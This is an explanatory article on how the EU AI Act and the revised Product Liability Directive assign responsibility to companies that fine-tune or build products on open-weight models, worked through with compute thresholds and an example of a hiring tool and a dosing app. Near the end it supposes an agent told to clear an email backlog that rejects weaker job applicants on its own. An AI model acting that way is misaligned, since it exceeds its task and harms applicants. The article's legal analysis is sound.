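# Who Is Responsible for a Modified or Embedded Open-Weight AI Model Under EU Law

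## Open-weight models, the companies that build on them, and two kinds of legal responsibility

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Companies take such models, often train them a little further on their own data, and build products around them. In the European Union, two laws determine which company is responsible for the resulting product. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) puts duties on those who make, sell and use AI, and public authorities enforce it. The Product Liability Directive, which the EU revised in 2024, gives people injured by a defective product a right to compensation, which they claim themselves in a national court.

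The AI Act has one test for deciding which company is responsible for a model and another for systems built on models, and the Directive has its own test. A company can be responsible under one test but not another.

### Weights, fine-tuning and integration

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that calculation that the developer sets through training. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops and has a file containing the weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

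Anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model without involving the developer. Customers of a hosted model, by contrast, send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can filter, change or switch off what they get. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change or disable the copies that other people already hold.

A model can have open weights without being open source. Some licences bar certain uses or exclude very large companies, and developers often withhold the training data and code. Both laws have exceptions for free and open-source releases, but each exception has its own conditions, so the label on the download page does little to show whether a model qualifies.

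In late October 2026, the Paris company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, which The Rundown AI covered in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure on a much smaller and more specialised set of text. The company doing it may adjust all the weights, but often it freezes them and trains a small additional set, called an adapter, which can be stored as a separate file. Either way, the model learns a vocabulary, a format or a task. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's learned refusals of harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Strictly speaking, the safety tests that the original developer ran before release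 covered a different model from the fine-tuned one.

A company can integrate a model into a product without changing its weights. The integrator writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a database or other software, perhaps filters its answers, and adds a user interface. The same weights can be used in a recipe helper and in a tool that screens loan applicants.

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence the world around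 it. A file of weights is a model, and it becomes part of a system when somebody adds the components that let people use it.

### The actors

The original developer trains the model and releases the weights. Under the AI Act, this developer is normally the model provider, meaning the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so a developer that gives the weights away can still be a provider if it does so in the course of a commercial activity.

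A fine-tuner trains that model further. Most fine-tuners do not become model providers. The Commission's July 2025 guidance sets the threshold mainly by training compute, at about a third of the compute used to train the original model. An integrator builds the model, fine-tuned or not, into a system or product. If it markets that system under its own name, it is the system provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company can also become the system provider when it alters or repurposes somebody else's high-risk system. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the model provider and the system provider can be different companies, each with its own obligations.

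A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that runs a triage tool is a deployer, but a patient using an app on her phone is not. One company can hold several of these roles at once, for instance by fine-tuning a model, building a tool on it, and using the tool in its HR department.

Under the European Union's liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation. This includes a bystander who neither bought nor used the product, but not a company. The Directive's term for the party facing the claim is "manufacturer", which means anyone who develops or produces a product, has it designed or made, or presents it as their own by putting their name or trademark on it. Software counts as a product, so a firm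 that makes only software can be a manufacturer.

### Regulatory duty and civil liability

Regulatory duties under the AI Act apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. A model provider must draw up technical documentation. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's strictest requirements because of their listed use or their safety role in a regulated product. Once the rules for these systems apply, the system provider must manage risks, keep records and put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements.

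Which authority enforces these duties depends on whether they apply to a model or a system. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most systems. However, according to recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, with some exceptions. A national authority will therefore usually supervise an integrator that uses someone else's model.

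Model providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101*, an unofficial copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office can also demand information, evaluate a model, require measures against its risks, and have it withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The fines go to public funds, and people harmed by the model receive none of the money.

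Civil liability starts from the damage. Under the European Union's directive a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. In exchange, the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
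- damage to property, leaving out the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

For other losses, or on other grounds, claimants can turn to national law on contract and on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), which the Directive leaves in place. Those rules differ from country to country. A proposed AI Liability Directive offered a way to align them, but it was withdrawn. Jahangir (2026) discussed the withdrawal with an Italian member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

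The AI Act does not change existing rights to compensation. Its recital 9, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 9*, leaves them "unaffected and fully applicable". A company can therefore break the Act without owing anyone compensation. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam-scoring software among high-risk uses. If a system provider sold such software in 2028 without the required technical documentation, it would breach the Act and an authority could fine it. But a student who got too low a mark would normally have suffered no bodily injury and lost no property or data, so the Directive would give her no claim. She might have one under contract or anti-discrimination law if she met the conditions of those rules.

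The reverse is also possible. An assistant that organises a family's photo collection might delete ten years of pictures. It has no high-risk use, and its maker may have complied with every AI Act duty that applies to it. But loss of private data is damage under the Directive, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires *or* that a person is entitled to expect. The second test does not depend on a regulatory breach. Regulatory compliance is not a general defence either, since the exemption in Article 11 covers only a defect that is itself due to compliance with legal requirements.

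A breach of regulatory duties can help a claimant prove liability. If a claimant shows that a product violates a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered", the court presumes that the product was defective. A failure to test for the error that injured the claimant might trigger this presumption, but a missing registration entry rarely would. The defendant may rebut the presumption, and the claimant must still prove the damage. The court separately presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect, or if the claimant shows that causation is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, for instance because the technology is complex.

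A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and a defendant that fails to do so faces the same presumption of defect. The files that the AI Act requires a company to keep for the regulator are obvious evidence to request.

### The calendar in December 2026

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
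| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market from that day |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

The AI Act dates match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For the first year, model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office spent that year in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with the makers of the most advanced models. It plans to continue these dialogues and reserve its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

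Both high-risk dates are later than originally planned. Duties for the Annex III uses were to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to recital 40, the European Union postponed the dates because technical standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities were running late. The postponement applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 25 as well as the requirements for high-risk systems.

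A system provider may also keep selling a type of high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if at least one unit of that type is lawfully on the market before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Recital 39 does not address whether replacing the underlying open-weight model with a newer one is a significant change, though in some cases it presumably would be.

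The Directive's liability rules cover products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers products placed on the market before that date. As first published, the new Directive covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", so a product launched on that day fell under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the 9 to an 8, and the correction appeared in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026.

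The two laws also take effect differently. The AI Act is a regulation and binds companies directly. The Directive binds the member states, which must each write it into national law by 9 December 2026, so an injured person will sue under, say, the French or Polish version. The versions should not differ much, because Article 3 forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than the Directive except where the Directive allows it.

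Compensation law therefore takes effect almost a year before the first high-risk duties. From 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective AI product whose use will later count as high-risk. But until December 2027 at the earliest, a claimant cannot use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to obtain the presumption of defect, because those requirements will not yet apply.

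### A running example

Suppose a company downloads, for free, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company accepts the licence and has no other dealings with the developer. It fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, builds two products on the result, and sells both in the EU under its own name after 9 December 2026.

The first product is a tool that ranks job applicants. Employers buy it, enter the applications, and get back an ordered list. The employers are deployers, and the applicants may never learn that the tool exists.

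The second is an app that advises consumers on medication doses. A user enters a medicine's name and some details about herself, and the app returns an amount and a schedule. She is not a deployer, because she uses the app at home for herself, and no professional checks its answer before she takes the dose.

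## When fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a general-purpose AI model

The articles of the AI Act do not specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. The definition of a model provider in Article 3(3) depends on who develops the model, and it is unclear whether further training of another company's model counts as development. Article 25 lists the changes that shift responsibility for a high-risk system to a new company, but the Act has no such list for models. The closest guidance is in two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which guide interpretation but impose no duties. According to recital 97, models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 limits the duties of whoever does this to the modification itself, but neither recital specifies how much modification makes a new model.

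Section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the current threshold.

### Significant change and the one-third criterion

The guidelines define a "downstream modifier" as anyone who changes a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. A downstream modifier becomes a model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality (roughly, the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual arithmetic steps).

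Nobody can tell from a model's weights how significant a modification is, so the Commission added an indicator that companies can calculate. It considers the modifier to be the model provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This is only an "indicative criterion". CMS likewise treats it as a rule of thumb and considers the significant-change test to be the main one.

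Modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. The second threshold is low because the Commission starts to regard language models as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that large and small models would be treated alike. The computation needed to train a model on a given text grows roughly in proportion to the model's number of weights. But the threshold does not adjust for differences in the amount of training data. The guidelines' annex lists one model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and another trained on 36 trillion. A company that trained each on a further 2 trillion tokens would far exceed the one-third threshold for the first model but reach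 only a sixth of it for the second.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, but they do not apply to product liability. On 18 July 2025 the Commission approved the content of a draft. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has the text in all 24 official languages and the communication approving the draft, but no separate act of adoption. The thresholds appear unchanged, since the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk was still giving the same one-third threshold and the same fallbacks in April 2026.

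### The running example in numbers

For large language models of the standard kind, the guidelines offer an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

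The original developer in the example trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company's fine-tune on 1 billion tokens took 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the threshold. If the company trained only an adapter, it used even less compute, because the frozen weights aren't updated.

The guidelines also allow a company to estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their speed, and the share of that speed actually used. Based on the annex's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, a server with eight H100s would finish the company's fine-tune in about 30 hours. It would have to run for almost 17 years to reach a third of the compute used to train the original model.

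Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so P cancels out of the comparison. The company would become a model provider if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, or more than 5 trillion in this case.

| | Training tokens (70 billion parameters) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
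| A much larger fine-tune | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Fallback threshold, no systemic risk | about 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The company's fine-tune | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |

Now suppose the company fine-tunes on 100 billion tokens. If the original developer has published its token count, the run is still only one-fiftieth of the threshold. If the developer has not published it and the company cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold applies. That threshold is 63 times lower, so the same run makes the company a model provider.

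How often this happens depends on how hard a company must try to estimate the original model's training compute. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and developers often disclose tokens or chip-hours. If the developer disclosed neither, the company could still argue that it is below the one-third threshold. Its 100 billion tokens could exceed a third of the original compute only if the developer had used fewer than 300 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter model with so little training would be noticeably weak. The guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin and do not address this kind of lower bound, but it would be strange to ignore it.

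### What a new model provider has to do

A company that passes the one-third threshold takes on the duties in Article 53(1), limited to its own contribution. It must document the modification for the AI Office and for companies that want to build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy for the data it added and must publish a summary of those data. A company outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), writing as compliance practitioners, consider these duties manageable because companies mostly need such records for other reasons. They are less sure about timing. A developer whose model was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and it is unclear what a company modifying that model in the meantime should do about information the developer does not yet have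 to provide.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The guidelines limit other duties to the modification, but do not state that limit for these. Such a limit would be hard to apply, because a company cannot test the dangerous capabilities of a modification separately from the model it modified.

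Providers that release their model as free and open source need not prepare either set of documentation (Article 53(2)), and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative (Article 54(6)). All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. A licence fails if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. It can require users to credit the original authors or keep the same terms on modified versions. It can also contain proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would put the public or fundamental rights at significant risk. Charging for the model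 disqualifies it, but offering optional paid support does not. Some indirect ways of making money also disqualify it, such as allowing free academic use but charging for commercial use, or hosting the model only on a website with paid advertising.

These conditions apply to the model the new provider releases. If the company in the example crossed the one-third threshold and did not release its fine-tuned weights, it would get no relief, even if the original developer's licence were permissive.

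The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. It rests on the idea that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to ensure, but publishing a model's weights does not assess or reduce its systemic risk.

### Cases that the criterion does not settle

The company sells its products under its own name, which may affect whether it counts as the provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers from the guidelines that, below the threshold, the original model provider stays responsible even for modifications it did not make, unless the modifier markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. An exception that broad would apply to many small fine-tuners, since most companies put their own brand on what they sell. It is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines' statement that a modifier becomes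 the provider *only* if the change is significant. The company in the example therefore probably does not become the provider, though a court could disagree.

The threshold is harder to apply to successive fine-tunes. Suppose one company trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion more tokens, and a second company trains the result on another 3 trillion. Each uses a fifth of the original compute, for a total of two fifths. The guidelines have no rule on whether to add these amounts. When the same company does both runs, it makes sense to add them, because otherwise anyone could avoid the threshold by splitting a run in half. When the companies are separate, adding would make the second responsible for the first one's work, but without adding, a heavily retrained model would have no model provider for the changes.

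The compute threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the April 2025 draft. The draft allowed for the developer's later modifications to its own model to create a new model, but under the final version they never do.

A related gap exists near the systemic-risk threshold, where compute is cumulative and includes the training behind any weights a company starts from. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. It has added less than a third of the original compute, but the total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. The model's provider has a duty to notify the Commission, yet the company that modified the model is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The Commission would have to rely on the general test of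 significant change to treat it as one.

Keeping a model in-house does not always exempt a company from a provider's duties. For a company that has passed the one-third threshold, the duties apply only once it places its model on the market, but the Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. An employer that retrained a model past the threshold and used it only to rank its own applicants would therefore be a model provider, though probably not if it used the model only to tidy up meeting notes. An employer that merely buys its staff access to a model already on the EU market is not that model's provider.

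Finally, a company can become a model provider without any fine-tuning, and so without meeting the compute threshold. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU, and an integrator builds it into a system that it sells in the EU. Under the guidelines, the model then counts as placed on the EU market, and the developer is normally its provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of the model in systems meant for the EU, the integrator is the provider instead.

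This could surprise a company that only downloaded the weights and wrote a user interface. Because the integrator has not modified the model, its duties cannot be limited to a modification, and it may have to document a training process it never saw. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) offers little help, since a licence that excludes a whole region does not leave everyone free to use the model. The integrator may also be infringing the licence. It is less clear what happens when the licence excludes the EU but the model can still be downloaded there, because the Commission lists putting a model in a public repository for download in the EU as an example of placing it on the market.

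### Whether compute is the right measure

The main objection to the criterion is that a small training run can change a model's behaviour considerably or weaken its safeguards. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Endal and colleagues object that the threshold can miss modifications that use little compute but greatly affect risk, and that downstream companies may find it difficult to measure whether they have reached it.

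In 2025, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg proposed looking at the type of modification instead. Their typology, as Endal and colleagues summarise it, ranges from using a model unchanged, through adjusting its settings, connecting it to a database or giving it standing instructions, to fine-tuning and distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one). They regard fine-tuning, distillation, changes to the core architecture and changes to the weights that defeat the safeguards as substantial. Changes that do not affect the model's risk profile, architecture, generality or purpose are likely to be insubstantial.

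The type of modification is easier to judge than compute, because a company usually knows how it changed a model but would have to guess how much compute someone else used. But fine-tuning is a broad category. If every fine-tune counted, a firm that fine-tuned a model on the format of its invoices would become a model provider, along with thousands of others.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung agree that downstream developers can add to a model's risks, so rules for the original developer alone may fail. But downstream developers are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly could be impractical and could hold back innovation. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that original developers will have to be responsible for reducing the risks of later modification, with direct rules for downstream developers where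 they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This approach is difficult to apply to open-weight models because the original developer has little control over downloaded copies.

The Commission's guidelines also suggest that the original provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee the effects of modifications below the threshold. They make the modifier responsible above the threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

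The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published a more direct alternative in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models Based on Behavioural Changes* (2025). The paper proposes measuring how differently the modified model behaves and treating it as new if the difference is large enough. This is much closer to what the significant-change test is about.

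It is hard to choose the tests and the cut-off. A model fine-tuned to return ranked lists of applicants may become useless for most other tasks, which is a big change but mostly harmless. Another model may score almost the same as before on a hundred tests but now answer one kind of dangerous request. An average of the changes in test scores would rank the first modification as more significant, although the second matters more. A company would also learn the result only after paying for the training, whereas it can calculate compute beforehand. The European Commission considers it hard at present to define a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant modifications even for a developer's own successive versions, and it treats them all as one model for legal certainty.

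The Commission defends the threshold mainly for its certainty and low cost. Its FAQ on the guidelines describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that the "vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". The threshold benefits small companies. The one in the example can tell in a minute whether it meets the threshold, whereas a set of behavioural tests might cost it more than the fine-tune did.

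But the FAQ and the guidelines differ on how firm the compute threshold is. According to the FAQ, a modifier becomes a model provider "specifically when" it uses more than a third of the original compute, which reads like a rule. In the guidelines, the third is an indication, and the legal test is still significant change. A company that used little compute to strip the safeguards from a systemic-risk model would therefore not be a model provider under the FAQ's wording, but quite possibly would be one under the guidelines.

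Endal and colleagues describe two approaches. A cautious company documents every modification as if the duties applied, while a more pragmatic one does so only when it has crossed the compute threshold or clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risks. The cautious approach would take little work for the company in the example, which would record where its 1 billion tokens came from and what the training changed.

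## When building on an open-weight model makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system

A company that builds its own product around an open-weight model creates a new AI system. If it sells that system under its own name, it is the system's provider from the start under Article 3(3) of the AI Act. Article 25 lists the ways a company can become responsible for a high-risk system that somebody else put on the market. It is often not needed to make a company that builds on an open-weight model the provider, because the weights the company downloaded are only a model and the article concerns systems.

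A company can be a system's provider without selling it. Article 3(3) also covers anyone who puts a system into service under their own name, which includes using it in-house, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. An employer that builds a tool on downloaded weights to rank its own applicants is therefore both the tool's provider and its deployer. The amount of training also makes no difference, because the one-third criterion applies only to model providers. A company that changed none of the weights can still be a system provider.

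### Taking over an existing system

Article 25 matters once a system is on the market or in use and another company rebrands, changes or repurposes it. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a copy of the text in force since 27 July 2026, has three triggers:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. If a recruitment agency resells the applicant-ranking tool under the agency's brand, the agency becomes the system provider, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently.
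- A company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. An employer might do this by adding a video-analysis function to the ranking tool.
- A company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. An employer might take a general chat assistant and set it up to sort job applications.

The original system provider then stops being the provider of that specific system.

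Some open-source downloads include a complete chat application along with the weights, so they are already AI systems. An employer that sets one up to rank job applicants changes the purpose of an existing system and becomes the system's provider under Article 25(1)(c). If the employer had downloaded only the weights and built the rest itself, it would have become the provider under Article 3(3).

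Article 25(3) sets a separate rule for high-risk AI systems that are safety components of regulated products. If a software firm builds such a component for an infusion pump, and the pump's manufacturer sells the pump and component together under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider of the AI system.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, so the change need not involve the model. CERRE lists fine-tuning and distillation among the changes that may matter, along with new tools, revised standing instructions, different output filters and new arrangements for human oversight. The change must also come after the system has gone on the market or into service, since anything a company does before then is ordinary development.

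The definition covers only changes that the system provider had not "foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not a substantial modification if the system provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

Finally, the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system provider had it assessed. "Affect" could cover improvements as well as declines, and one change can bring both. For example, a retrained model might rank applicants more accurately overall but less accurately if they are over 50. The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to that law, has a narrower test, under which, as CERRE summarises it, a modified product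 is new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. An update that improved accuracy for everyone would not make a product new under that test, and a court would probably not treat it as a substantial modification under the AI Act either.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, no matter who modifies the system. Under the Blue Guide, companies do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. The system provider can reduce the number of reassessments by planning for many changes at the outset, but this requires more testing before launch. A narrow plan costs less, but a customer who adjusts the system is then more likely to become its provider.

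### Duties, fines and the open-source exclusion

A company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system has the same duties as any other provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. It must also make the system appropriately accurate and secure, run a quality management system, carry out the conformity assessment, and register most Annex III systems in an EU database. After launch, it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

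Harmonised standards would make compliance easier, because a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026). Since the July 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to microenterprises.

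The maximum fine for breaching these duties is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, the same as for model providers, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the penalty rules. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but not if a company places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exclusion would therefore not help the company in the running example even if it published the ranking tool's entire code. It also applies only if the system itself is released under such a licence, so a proprietary product built on open weights does not qualify, whatever the weights' licence allows. The relief for open-source models rests on transparency, but the high-risk rules address harm to people such as job applicants, and an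 employer's access to the code does not protect them.

### The ranking tool and the medication app

The ranking tool is clearly high-risk. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their suitability profiles them, so the company could not avoid the rules by calling the ranking a suggestion. The company is the system provider and will have to carry out the conformity assessment itself once the rules apply, unless the tool is still covered by the exemption for systems already on the market.

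The medication app is high-risk for a different reason. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is itself a product covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the medical device rules, and needs a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. Software that tells a particular patient how much medicine to take has a medical purpose, so it is normally a medical device. It also normally needs a notified body's check because it informs treatment decisions.

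In July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation narrowed "safety component" to exclude systems meant only for user assistance or convenience. This does not help the company, because the app is the product rather than a component of one. Saying in the terms of service that the app offers general information would not help much either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms is insufficient if the product's overall presentation promotes them. An app that returns an amount and a schedule is hard to present as anything but dosing advice. The AI Act's duties for such products do not start until August 2028, but the medical device rules already apply.

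### Updates, assistants and agents

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* legally requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, neither seems to have appeared. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May, after missing a February deadline. The draft contains only a short warning about Article 25 and a note that separate guidelines are in preparation. Like the model guidelines, the high-risk guidelines are not binding.

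CERRE's June 2026 report describes several cases that the missing guidelines would need to settle. In one, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and its HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but the tool's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on such shifts, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the vendor made no such plan, the retailer has to test whether the shift affects compliance, and becomes the system's new provider if it does.

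CERRE recommends that routine updates generally not count as substantial modifications. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to one, though this would be another burden for companies.

The answer is easier if the retailer starts using the tool for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and the vendor did not assess the new data or the video function. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification.

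Even a planned update to one system can cause problems in others. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk and passes the score to others that advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The scoring system's vendor recalibrates it on data from more recent patients. This makes the scores more accurate, but their distribution now differs from the one the other systems' vendors tested. Together the systems may be less safe, even if none of them has undergone a substantial modification.

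A vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. According to CERRE, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the swap. A vendor cannot easily assess a model that does not exist yet, but it could specify tests that any replacement must pass. Without such a plan, the swap is probably a substantial modification. In that case, the vendor remains the system provider but needs a new conformity assessment. If an employer runs the tool on its own servers and installs the newer weights itself, the employer becomes the system provider.

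With open weights, the integrator at least decides when the model changes. This matters if its tool is exempt from the high-risk rules because it was on the market before the deadline, since a significant design change would end the exemption.

General assistants are harder to classify, because nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose. CERRE imagines a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees. The HR department still ranks applicants by hand, but staff use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and experience. CERRE finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the company a system provider.

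Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the assistant's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the original system provider's instructions, terms and sales materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. The assistant is then already high-risk, and the employer stays a deployer because Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not high-risk before. But if the materials consistently exclude recruitment, the employer may become the system provider by letting HR staff use the assistant to compare candidates.

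An employer that built its assistant on open weights is already the system provider, so its own instructions to staff help to define the assistant's purpose, and it cannot rely on another company's sales materials. If the employer forbids staff to assess applicants with the assistant and enforces that rule, the assistant should stay out of the high-risk category. If the employer says nothing about such use, the assistant might be high-risk.

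An agent, a system that plans and carries out steps by itself, could start a high-risk task without anyone choosing that use. For example, a manager might ask an agent to clear a backlog of emails, and it might reject the weaker job applications among them. Article 25(1)(c) fits this case badly because no company decided to change the agent's purpose. In an earlier paper on technological neutrality, CERRE (2025) argued that agents do not fit neatly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose model category, and that much of their risk depends on deployment choices.

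The draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. This helps determine whether an agent is high-risk, but not whether the original system provider or the company using the agent is responsible for it. The company can avoid much of the problem by limiting the agent's access, for example by preventing it from opening job applications or sending rejections, so that it cannot screen applicants.

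### What an integrator cannot find out

A company that becomes a system provider needs information about the model. The Act has two cooperation duties meant to supply it, but neither is well suited to open-weight models.

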